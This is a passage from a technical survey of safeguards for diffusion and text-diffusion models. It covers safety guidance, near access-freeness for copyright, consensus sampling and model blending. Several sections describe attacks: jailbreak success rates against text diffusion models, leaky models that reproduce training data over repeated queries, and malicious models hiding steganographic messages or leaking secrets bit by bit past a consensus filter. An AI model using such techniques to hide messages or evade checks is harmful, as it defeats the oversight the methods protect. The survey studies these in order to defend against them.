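SPELL pushes near-copies hardest, while Safety-Guided Flow barely pushes them and acts most strongly at a distance of σ. With many examples, Safety-Guided Flow pushes away from their average, weighted toward the nearer ones. The Safe Denoiser's code pushes in the same direction but with a different strength. Paired with SAFREE, Safety-Guided Flow lowered the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell to 5.1 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for the Safe Denoiser.

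### When the push has to act

All three methods act mainly in the early steps. In the Safety-Guided Flow paper, Kim and colleagues try to prove that this timing is right. They use a function h that is positive for safe samples and negative for unsafe ones. They assume that the repulsion always raises h near the boundary between the two, and that the model's own motion changes h at a rate of at most L × |h|. They conclude that, for a fixed total amount of guidance, pushing earlier is better.

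The reasoning holds on the unsafe side. There the model may move the sample further from the boundary, and the further away the sample is, the faster it may move, so an early push also prevents later drift. With L = 2 and a run of length 1, a push at the start has e² ≈ 7.4 times the effect of one at the end. But on the safe side, the same assumption lets the model pull the sample back towards the boundary, which could shrink an early push to 0.14 of its size. The proof applies the unsafe-side rule on both sides, so its assumptions don't establish that early guidance brings a sample across to the safe side. The case for stopping early also assumes that the unguided model never moves a sample from safe to unsafe after the cut-off.

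The experiments are better evidence. On the three sets of nudity prompts, attacks succeeded least often when guidance covered only the first 20 or 40 percent of the process. Moving the same guidance later made the results worse, and so did spreading a fixed total amount of guidance over more steps.

Kim and colleagues also measured copying in a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that had memorised a small set of photographs. The 95th percentile of generated images' similarity to training images fell from 0.437 to 0.328 with early guidance and to 0.317 with guidance throughout. FID improved from 41.2 to 32.4 with early guidance but worsened to 43.1 with guidance throughout, so extending guidance to the later steps gave little extra protection and much worse image quality.

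Stored images supply their content from the first step, whereas negative prompts take effect only after a delay. This may be why early guidance works here.

### Extending the method to text

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) applies the formula to text. The models it uses start from a row of masks and fill in tokens (words or pieces of words) over many steps. At each step, the network gives every masked position a probability for each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities replace the average clean image, so the identity still holds.

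The noise works differently for text, however. It could have turned a stored unsafe text into the current draft only if the two agree on every token filled in so far. A single mismatch gives the stored text a weight of zero, and after a few steps every stored text has a weight of zero. Yusuf and colleagues therefore give mismatches a small positive weight and average the score over the length of the text.

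They also replace the subtraction. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, the unsafe texts give them 0.9 and 0.1, and β is 2. The original formula would return −0.3 and 1.3, which are not probabilities. The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) instead uses

new probability ∝ p × (p / unsafe probability)^β

which gives 1.2 and 98.8 percent. It averages the unsafe texts separately at each position, so it can't represent a phrase that is harmful only as a whole.

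On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, SAD lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 38.4 to 32.6 percent for MDLM and from 19.8 to 14.8 percent for LLaDA, a larger model. In a smaller comparison on 100 prompts, SAD took 18 minutes and produced 33 percent unsafe outputs, about the same as the 32 percent from a method that resamples among eight parallel drafts, which took 8.7 hours.

Results against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, depended on the attack. The PAD attack exploits the way these models fill in many positions at once, and its success rate on LLaDA-1.5 fell from 43.6 to 29.0 percent. The DIJA attack surrounds the masks with fixed harmful text, and its success rate fell only from 64.3 to 62.8 percent. These figures use the best settings found for each defence, so they somewhat overstate how well the defences work.

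SAD also had the troubling side effect of cutting LLaDA-1.5's refusal rate on ordinary jailbreak prompts from 83 to 6 percent. One automatic judge still rated slightly fewer attacks as successful, 3.2 percent instead of 5.2, but in some other tests a second judge rated more answers as unsafe. Yusuf and colleagues suspect that the second judge reacts to the change in style, but say only human review could rule out real harm.

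To test memorisation, they trained MDLM on Wikipedia text until it could reproduce many passages. With a random 10 percent of the tokens hidden, the share of passages that an attacker could probably recover within 10,000 tries fell from 62 to 11 percent. With only 3 percent hidden, every passage remained recoverable.

Yusuf and colleagues state that SAD is not a safety certificate. They have no bound on the gap between the exact formula and their approximation, and η needs retuning for each model and example set.

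### What the examples leave out, and what they contain

Even the exact formula removes only what someone has marked as unsafe. Suppose 5 percent of a model's images are harmful and the examples represent four-fifths of them. Perfect sampling would remove those 4 percent, and the share of remaining harmful images would rise from 1 percent to 1.04 percent. In practice, the method also steers away from images that resemble the examples, so the choice of examples matters. SAD reduced LLaDA's unsafe outputs by 5.0 percentage points with examples from the same collection as the test prompts, but by only 2.2 points with examples from another collection of toxic text.

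Adding more examples helps only up to a point. For MDLM, the unsafe share fell from 37.8 percent to 31.2 percent with 1,000 texts, but only to 32.8 percent with 5,000. Yusuf and colleagues think the extra texts dilute the weight of the relevant ones.

The operator must also keep the material that the model is supposed to avoid. Blocking copies of a private photograph requires photographs of that person, and blocking a memorised document requires its text. Storing Stable Diffusion's compressed codes instead of the pictures offers little protection, since its decoder can turn them back into pictures. Operators therefore can't use the method for material they are not allowed to keep, and if they share the safeguard with its examples, they also share the material it is meant to block. Yusuf and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the correction to steer a model towards desirable examples,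 but this would work the same way with harmful ones.

Kim and colleagues answer that developers already hold such data to train their prompt and output filters. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* steers sampling with the gradient of a nudity detector instead of unsafe images, so the operator doesn't need to store any, although someone still had to train the detector.

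## Requiring several models to agree: copyright protection and consensus sampling

The Safe Denoiser needs a set of images to avoid, and SLD needs a list of harms. Another kind of safeguard works without either by comparing several models and keeping an output only if more than one of them could plausibly have produced it. If one model has memorised a photograph, or someone has trained it to hide messages in its pictures, the resulting images are improbable under the other models, so the comparison can catch them even when nobody knows what to look for.

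### Near access-freeness

US copyright law requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant had access to a work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a comparison between a model p and a "safe" model trained without the work. They call p k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work C, every prompt x and every output y,

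p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

where safe_C is the safe model for C and k is a number of bits. At k = 0 the two models are identical. At k = 10, p can make an output up to 1,024 times as likely as the safe model does.

The same bound holds for any set of outputs, such as everything that resembles C. If the safe model would reproduce a poem by accident once in 10³⁰ tries, a 10-bit model does so at most about once in 10²⁷. The bound gives little protection when the safe model is itself likely to reproduce the poem, for instance when the prompt contains the whole poem and asks the model to repeat it. Vyas and colleagues accept this because a word processor also reproduces whatever someone pastes into it.

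Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would take far too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half and train two models, q₁ and q₂, on one half each. If each work appears in only one training item, at least one of the two models is safe for it. If a work may appear in up to m items, splitting the data into m + 1 parts guarantees that at least one part doesn't contain it.

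### CP-Δ and CP-k

Their first algorithm, CP-Δ, gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It also measures the overlap of the two models, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. The minimum is never larger than q₁ or q₂, so p is at most 1/Z(x) times either of them. CP-Δ is therefore near access-free with k = log₂(1/Z(x)).

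Suppose each half of the data contains one work that its model has memorised and produces half the time, and that the models agree on everything else.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller value | CP-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the first half | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work in the second half | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All other outputs together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combination never copies, even though both models often do. Z is 0.5, so k is 1 bit. A variant of CP-Δ replaces the minimum with √(q₁q₂) and limits only the average number of bits. Like Composable Diffusion's AND, this variant uses a product of distributions.

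Sampling directly from the minimum is hard for large models. CP-k instead samples an output y from a model p, which can be any model, including one trained on all the data. It rejects y if p(y | x) is more than 2ᵏ times the probability under at least one of the safe models, and resamples until an output passes.

If a share ν of outputs passes, each surviving output becomes 1/ν times as likely, so the guarantee is k + log₂(1/ν) bits. A stricter threshold lowers the first term but raises the second. If a model gives every output a probability at most 2ᵏ times that under q₁ and at most 2ᵏ times that under q₂, the probability is also at most 2ᵏ times the smaller of the two. Summing over all outputs gives 1 ≤ 2ᵏ × Z, so no method can guarantee fewer than log₂(1/Z) bits. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an example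 from a word-prediction test, where most of the guarantees were above 1 even with the threshold at 1.

### The image experiment

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. They added many copies of two photographs to stand in for copyrighted works, and these copies made up about 2 percent of the training data. They split the data in half, with all the copies of one photograph in the first half and all the copies of the other in the second. The model trained on all the data reproduced both photographs, and the model trained on each half reproduced the photograph in that half.

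With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-k rejected 3.5 percent of the full model's images. None of 2,000 images from the protected model was a copy, judging by eye and by pixel differences. The bit counts fell into two separate groups, and the higher group contained all the copies and no other images. This was an easy case because it involved two heavily duplicated photographs that looked nothing like each other.

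The threshold is so high partly because Vyas and colleagues used the probability of the whole denoising path, including every intermediate noisy image, instead of the probability of the finished image. In a diffusion model, the probability of a finished image is a sum over all the denoising paths that could lead to it, which nobody can compute exactly. A bound on paths also holds for the finished images, but it may be much looser.

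A guarantee of 501 bits allows an image to be up to about 10¹⁵¹ times as likely as under the safe model. The guarantee may still be useful, because a typical CIFAR-10 image has a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. By this estimate, the chance of reproducing a given photograph exactly is below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. But the estimate covers only exact copies, and there are astronomically many copies with slightly different colours that would also be substantially similar.

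CPR, a later method, aims at near access-freeness by mixing scores during denoising.

### The clean-room objection

A small k does not guarantee that the model won't copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves this using two models built to leak.

The first construction defeats CP-Δ with a single prompt. The training procedure stores every work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose a user enters the description of a children's book in the first half of the data. The first model returns the book with probability 1. The second has no entry for it and almost always generates something else, but gives the exact text of the book a tiny probability, say 10⁻³⁰. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is then 10⁻³⁰ for the book and 0 for everything else. Dividing by Z, which is also 10⁻³⁰, raises the book's probability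 to 1, so CP-Δ returns it every time.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because k is about 100 bits for that prompt. The failure occurs because dividing by the overlap forces an answer even when the overlap is tiny. An operator could block the attack by measuring the overlap and refusing such prompts. CP-k would keep rejecting the book and might never return anything.

The second construction leaks the training data even when k is small for every prompt. The safe model answers every prompt by flipping a fair coin, while the leaky model answers prompt number j with a coin slightly biased towards the j-th bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the leaky model gives the correct bit 53.6 percent of the time. One answer reveals almost nothing, but the majority of 5,000 answers to the same prompt is wrong only about once in five million attempts. A user can recover the entire dataset by repeating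 each prompt this many times.

Here the guarantee weakens gradually. Each answer multiplies the possible advantage over the safe model by 2ᵏ, so the bound for n answers is n × k bits. With k = 0.1, the bound for 5,000 answers is 500 bits, which is useless for a short text. A strict limit on the number of queries would keep the bound useful, but users could get around it by opening more accounts.

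Nobody trains image models with lookup tables, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. The evidence from ordinary models is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained language models on data containing 600 passages repeated 40 times each, and CP-Δ clearly reduced how closely the output followed those passages. Cohen also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on text-to-image models. When they used a picture's original caption as the prompt, they obtained a copy 0.40 percent of the time with a single attempt, and 13.64 percent of the time when they queried repeatedly and kept the closest match. Optimised prompts raised these figures to 8.52 and 77.36 percent. But their version of CP-k kept a fixed share of the images instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply.

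The legal argument for near access-freeness is weaker than the mathematical one. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a copier can't defend himself by saying he would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees and adds that the defendant did have access to the work through the model. Any protection near access-freeness offers must therefore come from making similar outputs rare.

Cohen's alternative takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product without seeing the original. If a user's chance of copying a work would be at most β with a model trained without that work, it must be at most κ with the real model. The requirement covers everything the user does, including repeated prompts.

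Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single item changes the result much, provides such a guarantee. The bound is roughly κ = e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of copyrighted works in the data and ε measures how much one item can matter. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, keeping the risk κ below 10 percent requires β to be about 3 in a billion. (Cohen's example gives one in a million, but it leaves out the factor e^ε.) The guarantee also requires that no copyrighted material appear in more than one training item. Cohen calls this hopeless for the data behind a large general model but feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items.

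### Consensus sampling

In copyright protection, the models are honest and the only concern is what they have memorised. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) allows some of the models to be malicious. Its main example is steganography, which hides a message in an ordinary-looking image or text. When the best methods are used, inspecting the image can't reveal the message, but comparing the models' probabilities for that image can, because a model that hides a message is far more likely to produce its image than an ordinary model would be.

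The algorithm takes k models, where k is now a count and not a number of bits. The operator also sets s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. The operator need not know which models are the safe ones. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and generate an output y with it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k models and sort the results.
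3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is accepted, return it and stop. Otherwise start the next round.

After R rounds without an accepted output, the algorithm abstains and returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models and three possible outputs, of which C is unsafe, and s = 2.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
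|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Picking a model at random and returning its output would yield C with probability 0.33. One round of consensus sampling yields A or B with probability 0.25 each and C with probability 0.05, and abstains with probability 0.45. Only the third model gives C a high probability, so that probability has little effect on the result.

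Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk, meaning the probability of an unsafe output, is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof is short:

- Let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities of y, and g(y) the average of the s smallest. A round proposes y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y) / f(y). It therefore returns y with probability f(y) × g(y) / f(y) = g(y).
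- There are at most R rounds, so the total probability of returning y is at most R × g(y).
- Take any fixed group of s models. The s smallest probabilities of y can't add up to more than the probabilities that this group gives to y. So g(y) is at most the group's average probability for y.
- Add this up over all unsafe outputs. The total risk is at most R times the group's average risk. Since this holds for every group of s models, it holds for the safest one.

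The proof does not depend on which outputs are unsafe, so the bound applies to harms that nobody has defined or can detect. In the example, the two safest models have risks of 0 and 0.1, which average 0.05. The table compares the bound with the exact results, in percent.

| Rounds R | Abstains | Returns C | Bound on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 20 |
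| Unlimited | 0 | 9.1 | – |

The risk levels off because it cannot exceed the average risk of the safest models divided by Z, the chance that a single round returns something. Here that average is 0.05 and Z is 0.55, so the limit is about 0.091. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can guarantee a lower risk relative to the safest models without abstaining more often.

### The hidden-message test

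For images, Kalai and colleagues used Janus-Pro-7B, an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It builds a picture from a sequence of tokens and gives each one a probability, so multiplying these gives the exact probability of the picture. Consensus sampling needs this probability from every model, and ordinary diffusion models don't provide it.

The experiment used 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and three sources. Two produced ordinary samples from Janus. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of that source's pictures. With s = 2, the results were as follows, in percent.

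| Method | Abstained | Returned a hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0 | 33 |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37 | 0 |
| R = 2 | 23 | 0 |
| R = 3 | 10 | 0 |
| R = 4 | 0 | 0 |

With 30 prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 percent at 95 percent confidence. The theory gives a far stronger bound for hidden messages. The card number takes 67 bits, so the probability that an ordinary picture contains it by chance is about 1 in 2⁶⁷, and four rounds can raise that probability at most fourfold.

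The zero abstentions at R = 4 were partly luck. The two ordinary sources were the same model, and the third gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture 0. With those probabilities, a round accepts an ordinary picture three-quarters of the time and almost never accepts a doctored one. Each round therefore fails half the time, so the expected abstention rates for R = 1 to 4 are 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works on real image probabilities, but it does not show how often separately trained models would agree.

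Kalai and colleagues also ran a simulation with strings of 64 random bits, varying the length of the hidden message. Consensus sampling hardly suppressed one-bit messages, which the safe sources also produce half the time, but strongly suppressed longer ones.

### Little overlap, especially for diffusion models

If most of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − overlap / s)ᴿ, where the overlap is measured among the safe models. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, this is 0.9ᴿ, or 35 percent after ten rounds. Safe language models can overlap by far less than 0.2, because small differences in word choice add up over a long text. Chen and colleagues estimated the near access-freeness bound for a language model fine-tuned on medical abstracts and found that the bound, measured in bits, grew roughly in proportion to the length of the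 text.

Diffusion models could in principle use consensus sampling on whole denoising paths, just as Vyas and colleagues applied CP-k to them. The proof would still hold because it doesn't depend on what kind of object y is. But two models never overlap more on paths than on finished images, and they can diverge at any of a path's many steps.

Suppose a sampler adds random noise at each of 1,000 steps, and at every step two models' predictions of the next image differ by 0.3 standard deviations of that noise, measured across the whole image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, this is about half a percent of a standard deviation per value. The overlap between the two models' paths is about 2 in a million. With three models, two of them safe, an even chance of getting an image could take about 660,000 rounds under the formula. If the difference were 0.1 standard deviations,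 the overlap would be 11 percent.

Separately trained diffusion models often generate similar images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), two networks trained on separate sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), this happens across network designs, training procedures and samplers. The theory in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts that the models differ less as their training sets grow.

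However, two models can produce similar pictures without overlapping much. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. They agreed when they started from heavy noise but diverged when the noise was light, as it is late in sampling. The sampler adds little randomness in those late steps, so even a small disagreement makes one model's next image very improbable under the other.

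Kalai and colleagues suggest designing models to overlap. For example, several large models could each write a short hint for one small, trusted model, which then generates the output. Overlap is also easier to achieve when the answer is short, such as yes or no. Neither idea extends in an obvious way to generating detailed pictures.

### Shared flaws and repeated queries

The bound depends on how safe the safest s models are. For a 67-bit secret, their risk is practically zero, and even a million rounds would leave it negligible. The risk is higher for nudity and violence, which even the cleanest model that Friedrich and colleagues trained still produced. Three models like that would agree on many of the same unsafe images, and consensus sampling would let those through.

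For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, whereas many jailbreaks already work on models from different companies.

Abstention also protects less if the user can try again. In the three-model example, one round returns C 5 percent of the time, but a user who resubmits the prompt until they get an output receives C 9.1 percent of the time. An operator has to limit retries to keep the probability at 5 percent.

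A malicious model can also leak a secret piece by piece over many prompts. Kalai and colleagues prove that each response reveals at most log₂(R + 1) bits, because the malicious models have no more influence than someone who is shown R outputs from the safe models and may choose one or reject them all. At R = 4 the limit is about 2.32 bits, so leaking the 67-bit card number would take at least 29 responses.

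### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but always returns an output. If every round fails, it takes up to s of the rejected outputs, choosing those that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it drops the s smallest probabilities assigned by the models and adds up the rest. It then returns the output with the largest sum.

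The risk bound gains a term, (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ, where ρ is the chance that the fallback's choice is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible for large R, but that is true only when the models overlap well, and abstention is meant for cases where they overlap poorly.

With R = 1, the method has only one rejected output to return, so it is the same as picking a model at random. In the three-model example, it returns C 33 percent of the time at R = 1, 25 percent at R = 2 and 11 percent at R = 4. Consensus sampling returns C 5, 7 and 9 percent of the time at the same values of R. The fallback's last step makes C more likely here because, with three models and s = 2, it picks the output with the highest single probability, which is C whenever C is a candidate.

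The paper's experiments built "safe" distributions from the outputs of three language models on harmful prompts and simulated the unsafe models by distorting them. The table shows where the responses came from, in percent. The unsafe share is 100 minus the sum of the other two columns.

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 |
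| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9 | 0 | 32.1 |

The paper reports the first column as a large gain in safety, but the share of responses from unsafe models doubled in both settings. Among prompts that received an answer, the reliable version did better. With an unsafe minority, 83 percent of its answers came from safe models, compared with 72 percent for consensus sampling. The reliable version therefore suits an operator who must always return something. An operator who would rather return nothing than risk a bad output is better off abstaining.

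The experiment also recorded only which model produced a response, not whether the response was harmful. An unsafe model can generate a harmless answer to which the safe models assign just as high a probability, and consensus sampling is designed to accept such answers. Both methods fail all R rounds equally often, so in the tests where a minority of the models were unsafe, the reliable version would have needed its fallback for about 72 percent of prompts.

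## Switching and blending models during denoising: CPR, Mosaic and GuardPaint

Consensus sampling compares the probabilities that several models assign to a finished output, but diffusion models can't easily compute these probabilities. Another option is to combine the models while they generate a single image. A sampler can pass the noisy image from one model to another between steps, mix the models' predictions within a step, or use one model for part of the image and another for the rest.

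### Why two models can share a run

Dividing the denoising steps between models can improve quality or save time. The text-to-image system eDiff-I (Balaji and colleagues, 2022) uses several networks, each specialised for a different stretch of the steps. *T-Stitch* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can share a run even if they were not trained to work together. It used two sizes of DiT, an ImageNet model. With 100 steps, the large one takes 16.5 seconds to generate eight images and the small one takes 1.7. When the small model handled the first 40 percent of the steps and the large one handled the rest, FID did not get worse and generation was about 1.5 times as fast as with the large model alone.

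For this to work, both models must use noisy images of the same shape and must have learned from the same or similar data. Pan and colleagues compared the noisy images that the different DiT models produced during sampling and found them almost identical in the early steps but less alike later. Some of that similarity is automatic, because early images are still mostly the starting noise. The unchanged FID is better evidence that switching models doesn't reduce image quality.

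The small model can handle the early steps because they settle the rough layout, while the fine detail that it draws badly comes later. Pan and colleagues also tried this with versions of Stable Diffusion that others had fine-tuned for particular art styles. Starting with a small, plain Stable Diffusion model sometimes made the pictures fit their prompts better, perhaps because fine-tuning had weakened the larger models' ability to follow prompts. If the early model largely determines what a picture shows, a safeguard should use the trusted model for the early steps.

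### When unsafe content enters the picture

That advice holds better for generating images from text than for editing them. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied FLUX.1-dev, which generates images from text, and FLUX.1-Kontext, which edits a picture according to written instructions. At every step, they measured how much the patches of the new image attend to the text, the reference picture and each other.

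When the model generated from text, the text dominated only the first three steps. After that, the patches attended mostly to each other and refined what was already there. In editing, the reference picture remained the main influence for most of the run. A nude reference picture therefore keeps adding nudity to the result long after a text prompt would have had most of its effect, so a trusted model would have to do the denoising for much longer.

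The measurements, averaged over ten prompts, show where information comes from but not whether it is harmful. Yang and colleagues' own safeguard, UVR, is a more direct test. It finds patches that resemble stored examples of unsafe ones, weakens the attention through which unsafe content reaches them, and adds noise to them during the early steps. The table compares UVR with a version that adds the noise at every step. It gives the percentage of text-to-image outputs that still showed the unwanted content.

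| Noise added | Nudity | Blood | Weapons | Pikachu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.2 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 100 |
| Early steps only | 9.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 27.9 |
| Every step | 0.8 | 8.3 | 35.5 | 19.2 |

Intervening only early achieved most of the reduction in nudity, but a quarter of the images still showed blood that the longer intervention would have removed, so the later steps evidently affect whether unsafe content remains. The longer intervention barely changed the CLIP score, except for weapons, where the score fell from 30.9 to 30.0.

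Editing was harder to protect. Yang and colleagues had FLUX.1-Kontext edit 207 nude pictures, and 175 of the results still showed nudity without UVR, compared with 46 with it.

*Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called dual latent reconstruction to steer the early denoising steps. A detector first sorts the prompt into a category of harm and looks up a safe counterpart, such as "full clothing" for sexual content. A single diffusion network then starts two runs from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with the safe text. The sampler adds their noisy images together, with adjustable weights, while the sum still closely resembles the starting noise, then continues with the original prompt alone.

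The harmful prompt therefore controls all the remaining steps, so the method works only if the early steps have already ruled out the harmful content. Stopping early can even backfire, as in the reverse activation that Ban and colleagues found with negative prompts. The detector is another weak point, since it picked the right category at most 78 percent of the time. Vice and colleagues used the test sets' own labels in their safety experiments, so those results don't reflect the detector's mistakes.

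Blending can also continue for the whole sampling run. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) mixes the denoising steps of copies of one model, each fine-tuned for a different goal. The user sets the proportions for each image, so if safety were one of the goals, a user could set its share to zero.

### CPR: learning from private images without copying them

*CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) combines a safe model with one that draws on private images. A company might want its image generator to use customers' photographs, but training on them would make them hard to remove later. CPR instead keeps the photographs in a store and retrieves the few that best match each prompt, so deleting a photograph from the store is enough to stop the system from using it. The risk is that the output copies the retrieved photographs.

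The safe model is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which receives only the prompt. The other model is Stable Diffusion unCLIP, which can take an image's CLIP embedding in place of text, and CPR gives it the average embedding of the retrieved photographs. A weighted mix of the two models' predictions forms the private prediction. CPR then combines the private prediction with the safe one in one of three ways:

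- **CPR-KL** averages the two scores at every step. This is the diffusion counterpart of √(q₁q₂), the variant of CP-Δ that limits only the average number of bits.
- **CPR-Min** uses one prediction at each step, choosing the one with the larger error. A large error suggests that the model finds the image improbable, so this roughly imitates taking the smaller of two probabilities.
- **CPR-Alt** alternates between the two.

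CPR-KL gives the retrieved photographs less weight than the mixture it starts from. If the private prediction weights the safe model and the retrieved photographs equally, averaging it with the safe prediction gives the safe model three-quarters of the weight and the photographs one-quarter.

Golatkar and colleagues used 2,000 images from MS-COCO, a public collection, as the private store. They scored the generated images with TIFA, which uses a question-answering model to check how well an image matches its prompt. The safe model alone scored 81.4.

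| Photographs retrieved | Photographs alone | Unprotected mix | CPR-KL | CPR-Min | CPR-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 83.16 | 81.9 | 83.17 |
| 3 | 73.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

The private images improved the match by less than two points at best. The protected versions mostly scored higher than the unprotected mix, so protection did not reduce usefulness here. CPR's images were also less similar to the retrieved photographs, as measured by CLIP.

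For comparison, Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the private images and applied CP-k, which keeps generating until an image passes a probability test. This took 5 to 10 times as long as CPR for the same measured level of protection. CPR is faster because it needs only one run, although CPR-KL still doubles the computation at each step. CPR-Min also runs both models, to compare their errors. The sampler has no finished image to measure errors against, so it needs a substitute.

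### Whether CPR's guarantees hold

Golatkar and colleagues claim that all three versions are near access-free, which would limit how much more likely each version is than the safe model to produce any given image. The proofs assume idealised models, so the guarantee may not fully hold for real networks.

For CPR-KL, the proof assumes that the sampler takes an unlimited number of ever smaller steps and that the networks' errors shrink to zero. Golatkar and colleagues justify the second assumption by the networks' large capacity. Real networks keep some error, which leaves a remainder in the proof's inequality that extra steps cannot remove. The private prediction is also only a stand-in, because nobody trained a network on the retrieved photographs. Finally, every experiment used classifier-free guidance at a strength of 7.5, which changes the scores that the proof relies on.

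Even with a perfect sampler, CPR-KL would limit only the average number of bits. If the safe model had a 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰ chance of reproducing a certain photograph, CPR-KL with an average limit of 1 bit could still copy it about once in every 500 images.

The paper gives two arguments for the two switching versions. One uses a formula that links an image's probability under a model to the model's errors in predicting the noise added to that image. The smaller these errors are across all noise levels, the more probable the image is. Golatkar and colleagues add up the differences in error over only the steps that use the private prediction, so fewer private steps give a smaller bound.

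The formula is valid when one model is used throughout, but a sampler that switches models halfway is generally not the ideal denoiser for any single distribution. For example, suppose images have one pixel, the safe model produces N(0, 1) and the private model produces N(2, 1). The private model runs until α reaches 0.5, and the safe model runs the remaining steps. The table shows how much more likely a pixel value of 2 is under this sampler than under the safe model alone. The formula here includes the factor of ½ that makes it exact for a single model.

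| Calculation | Times as likely as under the safe model |
|---|---|
| Error formula | 1.6 |
| Actual, with fresh noise at every step | 2.4 |
| Actual, with a deterministic sampler | 4.5 |
| Private model for the whole run | 7.4 |

The formula understates the private model's influence in both cases. The error is larger for the deterministic sampler because the safe model then leaves the private model's early shift unchanged.

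The paper's other argument is sounder. It compares the probabilities of whole denoising paths, as Vyas and colleagues did for CP-k. Each safe step contributes a ratio of 1, because the two samplers have the same probabilities there, and each private step contributes the ratio of two bell curves. The argument accounts for the switching and holds for real, imperfect networks.

It requires fresh noise at every private step, which rules out deterministic samplers, although the paper lists one as an option. The ratio of two bell curves with different centres has no upper limit, so the bound can hold for typical paths but not for every path.

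The bound may also be too large to be useful. Stable Diffusion's compressed code for a 512 × 512 picture contains 16,384 numbers. If the two models' predictions of the next image differ in each number by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, a single private step adds about 118 bits on average, and 25 steps add almost 3,000. Golatkar and colleagues measured the ratio on generated images instead of deriving a bound, and they acknowledge that the true value can't be computed exactly. CPR has some experimental support as a way to reduce copying, but its guarantee is much weaker than the lemmas suggest.

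### Mosaic: a different model for each part of the picture

Removing a concept from a model can damage related concepts. Vice and colleagues give the example of a model edited to avoid violence, which left out both the knife and the meat when asked for a chef slicing meat. In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) try to limit such damage by using an edited model only where the unwanted concept appears.

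Mosaic uses FLUX.1-dev as the base model, plus one copy for each unwanted concept, with a small add-on that stops the copy from drawing that concept. At every step, the base model and all the copies predict a velocity for each patch of the picture. If the unwanted concept is Mario, for example, that copy's predictions differ from the base model's mainly where Mario is taking shape, so the size of the difference shows where the concept is in the picture.

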